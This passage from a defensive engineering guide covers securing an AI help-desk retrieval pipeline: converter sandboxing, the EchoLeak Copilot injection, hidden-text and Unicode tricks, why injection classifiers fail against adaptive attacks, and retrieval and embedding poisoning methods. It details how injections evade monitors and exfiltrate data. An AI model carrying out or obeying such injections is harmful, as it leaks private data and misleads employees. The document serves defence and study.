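| Network | None | Blocks requests to internal servers and the sending of stolen data |
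| Secrets | No keys in files or environment variables | Leaves nothing useful to steal |
| Memory and time | 2 GB and 60 seconds | Stops loops and runaway memory use |
| System calls | Only those the converter needs | Reduces access to the operating system's kernel |

The company should base its limits on its own documents. If its largest manual needs 700 MB of memory and 15 seconds to convert, these limits leave room for a bigger manual on a busy server. When a conversion reaches the time limit, the dispatcher must kill every process the converter started, including any office program running in the background.

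Temporary disk space needs its own limit because memory and time limits don't control it. Apache Tika's developers recommend a disk volume that can fill up without harming the host. They warn against tmpfs, a common type of temporary storage that keeps files in memory.

Some converters expect a network connection, for example to fetch linked images or to download a model that reads text in scans. Allowing outside addresses while blocking internal ones is hard to do correctly. Docling had a check that looked up a host name and rejected it if the address was internal. The request then looked up the name again, so an attacker who controlled the name could return a harmless address for the check and an internal one for the request. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44023* (2026) describes another Docling flaw, in which the library turned a file name supplied by a remote server into an unsafe local path. The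 help desk can avoid both problems by installing the models in advance and leaving out linked images.

Secrets can also get into the converter by accident. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, gives each container an access token for the cluster by default, so the operator has to switch this off for the converter. The operator also has to keep secrets out of the converter's environment variables, since a program often inherits all the variables of the program that started it.

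Dangerzone, a tool that lets journalists open suspicious documents, has a similar design. In *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone*, Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot (2024) assume that a determined attacker will find a flaw in the program that opens the document. That program therefore runs in a sandbox with no network access, no special permissions and a read-only file system. It turns each page into an image, and only the pixels leave the sandbox.

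A retrieval pipeline could do the same and then recover the words with optical character recognition, but this would be slower and introduce errors. Plain text is a reasonable alternative because reading it takes very little code. The converter returns a title, a list of page numbers and the text of each page, in a fixed structure. The dispatcher stops reading after, say, 5 MB, and rejects any result with other fields. It must not accept serialized program objects, which can run code when loaded.

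The dispatcher adds the file's identifier and sender from the upload log. If it took these from the converter, a hijacked parser could attribute the contractor's text to the IT department. The extracted text remains untrusted. Tika's developers warn that it can contain script links or control characters that affect a terminal, so a page that shows it to an administrator has to display these as plain characters.

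### Containers, seccomp, gVisor and micro-virtual machines

An operator can enforce these restrictions with several mechanisms, which differ mainly in how they protect the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls files, memory and devices, and programs use it through system calls. An attacker who controls the converter can exploit a kernel flaw by making unusual calls, and may then take over the whole machine.

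| Mechanism | What it adds | What stays exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | A separate view of files, users, processes and network | The host's kernel | Careful configuration |
| seccomp | A filter that blocks chosen system calls | Flaws in the calls it allows | Tuning, and failures when the converter changes |
| gVisor | A second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the converter and the host | Flaws in gVisor, and anything the operator connects to the sandbox | Slower file and network access, some incompatible programs |
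| Micro-virtual machine | A small virtual computer with its own kernel | Flaws in the software that provides the virtual hardware | Memory for each virtual computer, more to maintain |

A container can provide most of the design: a read-only file system, no network, an unprivileged user and resource limits. Its weakness is that it uses the host's kernel. A flaw called Copy Fail, disclosed in April 2026, affected many widely used versions of Linux, according to CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). It allowed a program to change the kernel's cached copy of any file it could read, four bytes at a time, which a read-only file system does not prevent. In *Copy Fail*, Im (2026) describes how an attacker could use the flaw to get from a container to full control of a Kubernetes host.

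Seccomp is a Linux feature that limits which system calls a process may make. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 of more than 300 calls, which its documentation describes as "moderately protective". DevOps Daily's *CVE-2026-31431 Copy Fail* reports that the filter most teams rely on did not stop the Copy Fail attack. A stricter filter could have stopped it, because the attack uses a kernel encryption interface that a document converter doesn't need.

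Seccomp can't replace the restrictions on files. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a filter can examine the arguments of a system call but can't follow a pointer to data in memory. A program passes a file path as a pointer, so the filter can't allow a write to one path and refuse another. Seccomp could have blocked the flaw in unstructured only by blocking legitimate writes as well.

With gVisor, the converter's system calls go to a substitute kernel called the Sentry, which handles them itself and makes only a small set of calls to the real kernel. Code in the converter therefore could not have directly called the part of Linux that contained Copy Fail. The Sentry is written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors common in C, the main language of Linux.

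By default, a converter running in the gVisor sandbox can still use the network and any files the operator has made available, according to gVisor's *Security Model*. The operator also has to set memory and processor limits on the host. A vulnerable copy of Tika in gVisor, with a network connection and a key in its configuration, would leak the key just as it would outside the sandbox.

How much gVisor slows a program depends on what the program does. According to gVisor's *Production guide*, programs that mostly compute should slow down little or not at all, and those that mostly read files or use the network should slow down more. *What is gVisor*, by the hosting company Northflank, suggests a slowdown of 10 to 30% for work that involves a lot of reading and writing. Converting one PDF is mostly computation, but an office program may open many small files when it starts. The company should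 time both on its own documents. Dangerzone's developers added gVisor without changing the software in their container, which suggests that ordinary converters can run in it.

Northflank considers gVisor's isolation weaker than a micro-virtual machine's because gVisor does not give each workload its own guest kernel on virtual hardware. gVisor's developers reply that a virtual machine depends on complicated software to imitate devices, and that this software can have flaws of its own. Both have an interest in the dispute, and neither compares actual escapes.

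Dangerzone's developers tried virtual machines and found them too much work to maintain across Windows, macOS and Linux. A company whose servers all run Linux would not have this problem. A tightly restricted container with gVisor would be adequate for the help desk. A business that converts documents for many customers on the same hosts has more to lose from an escape, so it has a better reason to pay for virtual machines.

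### Running both attacks against the design

Suppose the help desk accepts Outlook messages, runs the vulnerable version of unstructured and has attachment processing switched on. A message arrives with an attachment whose filename is a path to one of the converter's Python files. The library builds the full path and tries to write to it, but the operating system blocks the write because the file is read-only. If the conversion then fails, the dispatcher moves the message to quarantine.

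An attachment whose file name points elsewhere on the temporary disk could still overwrite another attachment of the same message, but the disk is deleted along with the converter. This protection works only if the converter can't write anywhere else. If an administrator adds a shared cache to make models load faster, an attacker could plant a file there for the next converter to load.

The Tika attack gets slightly further, because a PDF that names a local file can still make the vulnerable parser open it, and the contents may appear in the extracted text. The parser can read only the document and the converter's software and settings, so the company should put nothing in the converter that it would mind seeing in an answer. A request to an internal server fails because the converter has no network access. An entity that expands endlessly hits the memory limit.

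An attacker who takes full control of the converter through an unknown flaw can return any text they like. The contractor gains little from this, since the guide could have contained the same text. They gain more if an employee has read and approved the PDF, because the stored text may no longer match what the employee saw.

An attacker can also waste the converters' time. An account that submits eight files an hour, each taking 60 seconds, can occupy a converter for eight minutes of every hour, and eight accounts doing this would keep it busy constantly. The dispatcher can limit this by giving each sender a fixed share of the queue. It should also retry a failed file at most once, or a single document could crash converters indefinitely.

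The company can test these restrictions without a real exploit by replacing the converter with a harmless program that tries to write outside the temporary disk, contact the metadata service, find a key, use 3 GB of memory and run for two minutes. Every attempt should fail. Tika's developers supply a similar tool, MockParser, which imitates endless loops, memory exhaustion and oversized output. Repeating the tests after each change to the server would reveal a shared directory or access token that someone had added by mistake.

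An attacker could still escape through a flaw in gVisor or the host's kernel, so the machine that runs the converters should not host a database. The only key on it should be the one the dispatcher needs to hand over its results, and that key should not allow direct writes to the database.

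## Checking extracted text for hidden instructions

Once the converter has turned the contractor's guide into plain text, the sentence hidden in white type on page nine looks like any other. When the pipeline retrieves the chunk containing it to answer an employee's question, the sentence enters the model's prompt beside the operator's rules. Developers train these models to follow instructions written in ordinary language, but a model cannot reliably tell which instructions in its prompt come from someone authorized to give them. It may therefore act on the contractor's sentence.

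Adding an attack to a document can lower the document's search ranking, so the attack may never reach the model. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) describes a test that added attacks to documents and then rebuilt the search index. About 20% of the documents that had ranked tenth dropped out of the top ten, as did about 12% of those that had ranked sixth. The model may also ignore an instruction that reaches it. In a small experiment described in *RAG 架構的攻擊面全解* (Eric, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese developer site, the attack text reached the model five times and the model did its normal task each time. By contrast, *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that, for compliance paperwork, instructions planted in source documents succeeded 57% of the time. The outcome depends heavily on the model and on what the attacker wants.

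### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mail, files and chats to answer questions. Microsoft's entry for CVE-2025-32711, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, describes it as a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Ravia (2025), whose team at the security company Aim found the flaw, gives the details in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

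The attack began with an email to an employee, who did not have to open it or click anything. The email covered many ordinary workplace topics so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions, but the researchers had worded theirs as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned AI. When the employee later asked about one of the topics, Copilot followed the email's instructions to put the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the information out.

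Two more defences failed. Copilot removed external links from its answers but did not recognise an alternative way of writing them. The page restricted images to approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft Teams address that would fetch any other address on request, so the researchers sent the data through it.

The attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any files and messages Copilot had retrieved. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3. The US National Vulnerability Database lists it at 7.5 because the attack was scored there as neither crossing from one security domain into another nor altering any data.

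Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft found no affected customers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot now strips the alternative links and embedded images from incoming external content.

Similar flaws were found before and after EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) records a Copilot flaw from February 2024 that let an emailed injection collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link, which the user had to click. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The request that leaked the data came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company might have had no trace of it in its own logs. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists another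 Copilot injection flaw, with a score of 7.1.

### Comparing the page with the text

The help desk's first check looks for words that the converter extracted but a reader would not see. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists many ways to hide such words in a PDF. The text can be white, tiny, transparent, covered by an image, placed beyond the edge of the page, or put in a layer that is switched off. It can also use a font that draws every letter as a blank.

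Murray's tool draws the relevant part of the page as an image, reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and reports any extracted words that the image lacks. It works this way because a separate rule for each method of hiding text would always miss new methods. To save time, the tool checks only passages that resemble one of ten typical injection phrases.

The tool found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that contained one, and raised three false alarms on 3,257 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference. Murray found many of the 113 documents by searching the web for the same kinds of phrase that the tool looks for, so the first result is weaker evidence that it would catch other hidden prompts. The sentence in the VPN guide, which tells the assistant where to send people with password problems, may not resemble any of the ten kinds of phrase.

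The help desk should therefore compare every page. Because OCR makes mistakes, it could ignore single missing words and hold a document only when, say, eight words in a row are missing from the image. The drawing program also parses the contractor's file, so it needs its own sandbox. It probably also needs a longer time limit than the converter's 60 seconds, since Murray's tool took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a laptop.

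For white text in a résumé, OWASP recommends extraction tools that "ignore formatting and detect hidden content". A tool that discards the formatting first, however, loses the evidence that the text was hidden. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, measured how much formatting helps detection. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions, and trained a detector on both the extracted text and the PDF's drawing commands. On 2,919 held-out files, it caught 971 of 973 attacks and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 clean files, or 4%. Prompt Guard, a detector from Meta that saw only the extracted text, caught about 25% of attacks.

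The test files came from the same generator as the training files, so the detector would probably do worse on real uploads. It also failed on instructions spelled out by the first letters of successive lines, ranking such a file above its clean version only 42% of the time, when guessing would get 50%.

Word files need the comparison too. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a compliance report with a false security certification in text marked as hidden. Two common Python extractors returned the hidden text as ordinary content. Some extractors make the opposite error and drop footers, footnotes and text boxes. In another example, a manual lost its pressure limit this way. So the check should also report words that are visible on the page but missing from the extracted text.

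Comments, image descriptions and document properties don't appear on the printed page. The help desk has little use for them in answers, so the converter can leave them out. If a company needs image descriptions, it can store them in a separate field and check them as untrusted text.

An attacker can avoid checks for hidden text by writing the instruction in visible black text. As Ravia describes it, EchoLeak depended on wording, so a search for hidden text would probably have found nothing.

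### Normalising characters

Text can also contain characters that are invisible or misleading on any page. Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, includes zero-width characters, which take up no space. If an attacker puts one in the middle of "ignore", a filter that searches for the word won't find it, but a model may still understand it. Another range of invisible characters duplicates the Latin alphabet, so an attacker can hide a whole sentence.

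*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for injection in RAG, describes a pipeline that strips control characters and applies NFKC, a standard conversion. NFKC replaces variant forms of a character, such as full-width letters, with the ordinary one. It does not turn a Cyrillic "а" into the Latin "a" it resembles, so the help desk also needs a check for words that mix alphabets.

NFKC can also damage harmless text. For example, it turns 10² into 102. The help desk can run its checks on a normalised copy and use the original for answers, with invisible characters removed. Some of these characters have legitimate uses, such as in Persian spelling and emoji, so a company with multilingual documents would need exceptions. A long run of them in an English VPN guide is reason enough to hold the file.

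### What classifiers miss

The next check is a classifier, a model that scores each passage by how likely it is to contain an injection. Scores above a threshold chosen by the operator raise an alarm. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three released classifiers and a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, that answered yes or no. He set each threshold so that 1% of harmless standalone prompts would raise an alarm, and applied it unchanged to emails and tables with an instruction added at the end. Sixty of these attacks inserted scams or misinformation, and another 150 changed the model's task, for example by making it answer in another language.

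| Detector | Scams and misinformation missed | Changed tasks missed | False alarms on clean documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 65.0% | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 21.7% | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 90.0% | 96.7% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 46.7% | 80.5% | 0.1% |

The last column shows how badly a threshold can work on a different kind of text. ProtectAI's false-alarm rate rose from 1% on prompts to almost 40% on documents. Qwen usually scored attacks above clean documents, but the threshold was too high to flag most of the attacks. Operators should therefore set the threshold using their own documents.

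Biswas emphasises that the classifiers rated the attacks they missed as almost certainly safe. For the three released classifiers, this is largely because the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so any missed attack had a score near zero. The misses still mattered, because about two in five attacks worked when he tried them on two small open models, and the classifiers had missed more than half of the successful ones.

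He also found that the misses seem to occur because the sensible text around an instruction disguises it. ProtectAI gave harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document, but meaningless padding of the same length did not lower the score. The larger Prompt Guard model hardly reacted to such instructions in either setting, which suggests that it responds to harmful subject matter.

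A language model used as a judge can also fail by obeying the text it is judging. When Biswas added a sentence saying that the content was safe, the judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. The same sentence made ProtectAI and the larger Prompt Guard model much more likely to flag the text.

IT manuals are hard for any classifier because they consist largely of instructions. "Ignore the warning and continue" may be correct advice for installing a VPN client. ProtectAI flagged 46% of harmless prompts that contained typical trigger words. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) proposes judging the retrieved text together with the question, since a phrase can be safe in one context and unsafe in another. This could reduce false alarms, but the check can only run at query time because no question exists when the document arrives.

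### Attackers who adapt

All these figures come from attacks written without a particular detector in mind. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used an automated search that revised its attacks based on the detector's score. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against a fourth. Many of the successful texts read like routine company policy, so a detector could not have flagged them without also flagging much legitimate text. The researchers still consider detectors a useful but limited component because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

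The VPN contractor never sees the help desk's scores, and the portal should not reveal them in its rejection messages. Hiding the scores gives only limited protection, because several of these detectors are free to download and an attacker can test a document on their own computer.

Retraining a detector on new attacks can make it flag more harmless content. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a retrained detector that stopped every attack in a set of malicious web pop-ups, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% with one web agent and 76.7% with another. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a much smaller test in which a new detector caught 19 of 20 attacks at first and none after the attacks were adapted to it.

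### Instructions split across chunks

A classifier that scores one chunk at a time can miss an instruction that begins in one chunk and ends in the next. The help desk can avoid accidental splits by scanning the document in 300-word windows that start every 150 words, before dividing it into chunks. Any instruction of up to 150 words then falls entirely within at least one window. Longer windows could leave text unscanned, because some classifiers cut off their input after 512 tokens, which is somewhat under 400 words of English.

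An attacker can also split an instruction deliberately. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) split instructions into two fragments and added a sentence that prompted the model to combine them. They tested seven models that used tools to handle email, code and chat messages. With the fragments far apart in one long text, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on average, compared with 33% for a similar search that kept the instruction whole. With the fragments in separate search results, it still succeeded 41 to 48% of the time, although one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, resisted every attempt.

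These numbers may overstate the risk to the help desk. The fragments have to reach the model together, and the researchers could try each attack on the target up to 129 times. The attack never worked on the four models they tested without filler text between the fragments. The shortest filler that worked was 2,000 tokens, and the help desk's five chunks total only about 1,000 words.

Scanning the assembled prompt at query time catches some attacks split across passages, but not all. *TopoGuard* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) studies passages that are harmless individually but suggest a false connection when read together, such as one about a company's home city and one about crime in that city. Four text filters did little better than chance, even when given all the passages together. The paper's own method measures how closely the retrieved passages relate to each other. At a 1% false-alarm rate,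 its best version caught 35% of the attacks on one set of questions and 7% on a harder set.

### Ten thousand alarms for 95 attacks

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the company scans 1,000,000 chunks, of which 100 are malicious, with a detector that catches 95% of attacks and has a 1% false-alarm rate:

Real alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95

False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

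Total: 95 + 9,999 = 10,094

Share that are real: 95 / 10,094 ≈ 0.94%

About one in 106 alarms would be a real attack. Reviewing every alarm at two minutes each would take about 336 hours, or more than eight working weeks, and five malicious chunks would still be in the store.

Raising the threshold reduces the work but misses more attacks. The size of the trade depends on the detector. The last two rows below use invented figures to show its general shape:

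| Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 33% |

The company also needs enough harmless text to measure a low false-alarm rate. *PVDetector* (2026) follows earlier work in setting its 1% threshold on 100 harmless queries, so one false alarm more or less changes the measured rate by a percentage point. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, a company would need to test about 3,000 harmless chunks without a single alarm, and the chunks should come from many different documents.

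The same arithmetic applies to single uploads. If each of the 24 chunks in a clean guide has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%, so the help desk would hold about one clean guide in five. At ProtectAI's 40% false-alarm rate, it would hold almost all of them.

### Deciding what a person reads

The help desk can make review manageable by using more than the classifier's score. It should group alarms by document, because a reviewer who finds one bad chunk will check the rest. Hidden text is stronger evidence than a high score and should be enough on its own to hold a document. The threshold should be lower for documents from outsiders than for those from IT staff, and lower for documents going into a collection that many employees search.

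If a guide gives a web address, phone number or bank account that isn't on the company's approved list, someone should confirm it, whatever the text's score. This rule catches the false portal address in black text, which every check so far would miss. It won't catch bad advice that contains no new address, such as a recommendation to switch off a security setting.

The reviewer should see the page image beside the extracted text, with invisible characters marked. Approval should apply to a hash of that exact text, so a later conversion that produces different text needs a new review.

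Checking a random sample of the passages that raised no alarm would reveal little, since only five of about 990,000 would be malicious in the example. The company can learn more by regularly submitting harmless test injections in the styles it expects from attackers and counting how many raise no alarm.

### Source labels

Every chunk already carries its upload's identifier, which can be used to trace the sender. The ingestion service should also label each chunk as internal or external and record the results of the checks.

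The assistant can use labels to show the model which text is external. Reddy and Gujral suggest wrapping external text in markers and telling the model never to follow commands inside them. The program that adds the markers must first remove any copies of them from the document. Otherwise, an attacker could include an end marker in the document to make the text after it look trusted.

Markers alone are weak protection. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting, a defence that uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Labels are more useful to ordinary code, which can act on them regardless of the text's content. For instance, the code could leave external chunks out of any prompt that contains a confidential file.

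### Filtering the text or limiting the model

One argument for filtering at ingestion is that the original file is still available at that point. Slow checks are practical because they run only once per document, and a person can read a suspicious passage before it affects any answer. Filtering can also catch false statements, which can mislead an employee even if the model has no access to anything sensitive.

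Critics reply that filtering has to work on every document, even though attackers can rewrite theirs until they pass. They would rather limit the damage a successful injection can do. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about these attacks, calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft, however the attacker words the instruction. *Trust No AI* reports, for example, that Amazon closed a leak in its Q assistant by no longer making links in answers clickable.

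For the help desk, the main limits would be these:

- The assistant searches only documents that the employee asking may read.
- Its answers load no images, and ordinary code removes links to any site outside a short list.
- No site on that list fetches or redirects to other addresses on request, as the Teams address did in EchoLeak.
- The model can't send messages or change accounts. If the company later lets it reset passwords, the employee confirms each reset on a screen that the model doesn't write.

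Defenders of filtering can answer that limits on an assistant fail too. EchoLeak got past Copilot's link removal and image restrictions. Limits also make an assistant less useful. Reddy and Gujral accept that Copilot may miss relevant information if it ignores external email. Limits also do little about false answers. An employee who reads that the password portal has moved can type the new address by hand. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* includes among its defences a rule that every answer must quote its source, but an assistant could follow that rule by quoting the false guide accurately.

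There is much better evidence about filters than about limits on the model's access or its ways of sending data out. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke relies on such limits, so their results don't show how well limits work. EchoLeak shows that limits can fail because of coding mistakes. Still, a developer can find and fix a link format that the code overlooked, but no one can list every way to word an instruction for a filter to catch.

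An assistant that reads private mail or can act on accounts therefore needs the limits before it goes into service, even if it has a classifier. The help desk assistant only answers questions from manuals and policies, so its main risk is giving a wrong answer. For that assistant, the page comparison and the review of unfamiliar addresses are more useful than restricting the model further.

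## Finding documents and vectors built to win searches

The contractor's false portal address can do harm only if the assistant retrieves it. Retrieval poisoning means adding content designed to come up for questions the attacker has chosen and to change the answers.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, state two conditions that a poisoned text must meet. For a target question Q and an attacker's chosen answer R, they require of a text P:

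Retrieval condition: P is among the k passages that the search returns for Q

Generation condition: the model answers R when it reads Q with P as its only context

In real use, the model reads P alongside other passages. The researchers reason that a text that misleads the model on its own is more likely to mislead it when other passages are present.

### Five texts among millions

PoisonedRAG, presented at USENIX Security 2025, was the first paper to systematically demonstrate an attack that meets both conditions. An earlier paper, *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), generated passages that rank highly for groups of similar questions. In PoisonedRAG's tests of that method, the search returned almost all of the passages, but the model gave the attacker's answer at most 3% of the time because the passages were meaningless.

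Each PoisonedRAG text starts with a copy of the target question, which places it close to that question whichever embedding model the system uses. The rest is a passage of about 30 words, generated with GPT-4, that states the false answer. The attacker tests the passage by giving it to a model with the question, and generates another if the model doesn't produce the false answer. This took between one and three attempts on average.

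The researchers planted five texts for each of 100 questions from each of three public question sets. The system retrieved five passages per question and passed them to PaLM 2, a Google model. The last two columns show what happened when they planted only one part of the text:

| Question set | Texts in the store | Attack succeeded | Copied question only | False passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
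| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 3% | 69% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 6% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 2% | 57% |

The copied question ranked highly every time but contained nothing false for the model to repeat. The false passage often did well without the copied question, because a short statement on the right subject tends to rank highly. The VPN contractor may therefore need no special technique, since a plain paragraph about the password portal is already close to questions about it.

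The high success rates depend partly on how many texts were planted and how many passages were retrieved. With five of each, the attacker's texts usually filled the whole context, and the model had nothing correct to compare them with. Success fell when the system retrieved more than five passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when its texts outnumber those with the correct answer. Zou and colleagues instead found that success rose gradually as more of the five passages were malicious. Their questions also had short factual answers, and the models they tested are now several generations old.

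### Covering a whole topic

An attacker using PoisonedRAG needs to know the question, but employees phrase their questions in many ways. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) planted PoisonedRAG texts on a topic and then asked 5,000 other questions about it. At least one planted text appeared in the results for 90.8% of the new questions in a store of 10,000 documents, but for only 9.6% in a store of 100,000, because more genuine documents competed for each question.

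Their own attack uses only ordinary text and needs no access to the store or its embedding model. The attacker uses a language model to generate likely questions on a topic, then writes documents that each target a different group of those questions. A few more documents cover what the groups have in common. For example, every document recommends the same product and gives the same reason.

With 40 such documents in a store of two million, at least one reached the top five for 72% of unseen questions, and the attack changed the answer as intended for 29%. With 60 documents, the figures were 74% and 31%. On questions that real users had written, the attack succeeded 24 to 26% of the time. These rates are far below PoisonedRAG's, but the attacker did not know the questions in advance. One account could upload 40 documents in five hours at the help desk's limit of eight files an hour.

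Chen and colleagues designed the attack for HNSW, a common index that links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows these links toward the question, comparing the question with only part of the store. The shared documents helped the search move from one planted document to the next, mainly when the search examined few candidates. With a more thorough search, the advantage specific to the index fell below one percentage point. Most of the attack's success seems to come from covering many questions, so a different index would offer little protection.

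### Vectors near the centre

An attacker who can supply vectors directly, for example in a dataset or snapshot, does not have to write text that matches any question. In Li and colleagues' Black-Hole Attack, the attacker places vectors near the average of many stored vectors, where they become close neighbours of most questions.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose a store holds chunk A at (1, 0) and chunk B at (0, 1). The attacker averages them to get (0.5, 0.5), then scales the result to length 1, which gives about (0.707, 0.707). The cosine similarities with three questions are:

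| Question | Chunk A | Chunk B | Planted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

The planted vector is the top result for the first two questions, each of which should have returned a different genuine chunk first. It ranks second for the third question, which matches chunk A exactly. The length rule at intake would accept the planted vector because its length is 1.

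In two dimensions, the planted vector soon loses this advantage as chunks are added. With a chunk at every whole degree between A and B, every question in that range has a genuine chunk within half a degree, and the planted vector at 45 degrees duplicates one of those chunks.

Hundreds of dimensions leave much more room between chunks. Suppose 100 chunks on one subject all have length 1, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with every other. Only two such vectors fit in a plane, but 100 fit easily in 768 dimensions. A new question also has a similarity of 0.5 with each chunk. The similarity between the question and the average of the chunks is then:

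Length of the average = √((1 + 99 × 0.5) / 100) = √0.505 ≈ 0.711

Similarity with the question = 0.5 / 0.711 ≈ 0.70

The planted vector scores 0.70, compared with 0.5 for every genuine chunk, because averaging cancels most of what is unique to each chunk and keeps what the chunks share with one another and with the question. A chunk that answered the question directly and scored 0.8 would still rank first, but four copies of the planted vector would take the other four places.

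Li and colleagues give a more general argument using ordinary distance. If the stored vectors follow a normal distribution, the average squared distance between two vectors is about twice the average squared distance from a vector to the centre. In many dimensions, almost all distances are close to their average, so even the nearest of thousands of chunks is usually farther from a given vector than the centre is. In few dimensions, distances vary widely, and some chunk is usually closer than the centre. In simulations, a vector at the centre was almost never the nearest neighbour in 10 dimensions, but could be the nearest neighbour of every point in 1,000 dimensions.

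Real stores cover many subjects, so vectors planted near a single centre are retrieved for only some questions. The attacker therefore divides the stored vectors into clusters, more than 3,000 in the main tests, and plants vectors near the centre of each. The planted vectors made up 1% of the store. Across three embedding models and three question sets, at least one planted vector appeared in the top ten results for 46 to 94% of questions, and planted vectors filled 30 to 77% of all top-ten places. In tests with one of the models, a tenth as many planted vectors filled 15 to 41% of those places.

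The answers also got worse. A question-answering system's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on MuSiQue, a harder dataset. These scores don't measure how often the answers repeated a claim the attacker had chosen.

The attacker does not need the store's own vectors. Li and colleagues collected questions from public datasets, converted them to vectors with the store's embedding model, grouped these into clusters and planted a vector at the centre of each. The planted vectors took more than 30% of top-ten places on 10 of 14 datasets. The attack was weak on the other four, where questions and documents had very similar vectors.

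One defence was to find vectors that appear in results unusually often. The researchers sampled about 0.1% of the stored vectors, used them as test queries and counted how often each vector came up. They ignored vectors that never appeared, took the median count of the rest, and removed any vector with more than twice that count. The table shows the share of top-ten places that planted vectors held before and after:

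| Question set | Planted using the store's vectors | Planted using public questions |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% → 7.1% | 93.4% → 91.9% |
| MS MARCO | 54.9% → 1.5% | 39.0% → 17.4% |
| Natural Questions | 52.9% → 1.6% | 81.5% → 68.1% |

The check largely failed in the last column because it used documents as test queries, and questions occupy a somewhat different region of the embedding space. Testing with employees' real questions should help, though Li and colleagues did not try it.

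They also tried three ways of adjusting all the vectors to reduce the advantage of those near the centre. The most useful subtracts the average from every vector and rescales the result. Planted vectors then took only 2 to 12% of the places in search results, but searches returned only 59 to 77% of the results they should have. Few companies would accept that loss in normal use.

### Data hidden in vectors

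*VectorSmuggle* studies an attacker who wants to steal data rather than win searches. An insider who can write to the ingestion pipeline encodes secret data in small changes to the embeddings, and the insider or an accomplice later reads it from a database backup. Search still works, and a tool that scans documents for leaks doesn't detect the data because it is in the embeddings.

The study tested two standard outlier detectors, Isolation Forest and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), after training them on clean vectors. Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen altered vector as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

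| Change to the vectors | Cosine with the original | Isolation Forest | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak random noise | 0.964 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Stronger random noise | 0.874 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| The same offset added to every vector | 0.527 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Small rotation | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This test used only 68 chunks, but small rotations were just as hard to detect among 16,763 chunks of medical text. A rotation turns a vector without changing its length, and a small rotation leaves the vector among its usual neighbours. Larger rotations can hold more data but are easier to detect. When they held 256 bytes per vector, the SVM's score rose to about 0.9.

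Attackers who know the detector can evade it more effectively. In another test, vectors adjusted to fool the SVM were rated as more normal than clean ones, while their cosine similarity with the originals stayed above 0.99. The study did not show that vectors altered in this way could also hold hidden data. Still, an outlier detector is better used to find faults and careless attacks than to guarantee that vectors are genuine.

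### What a signature proves

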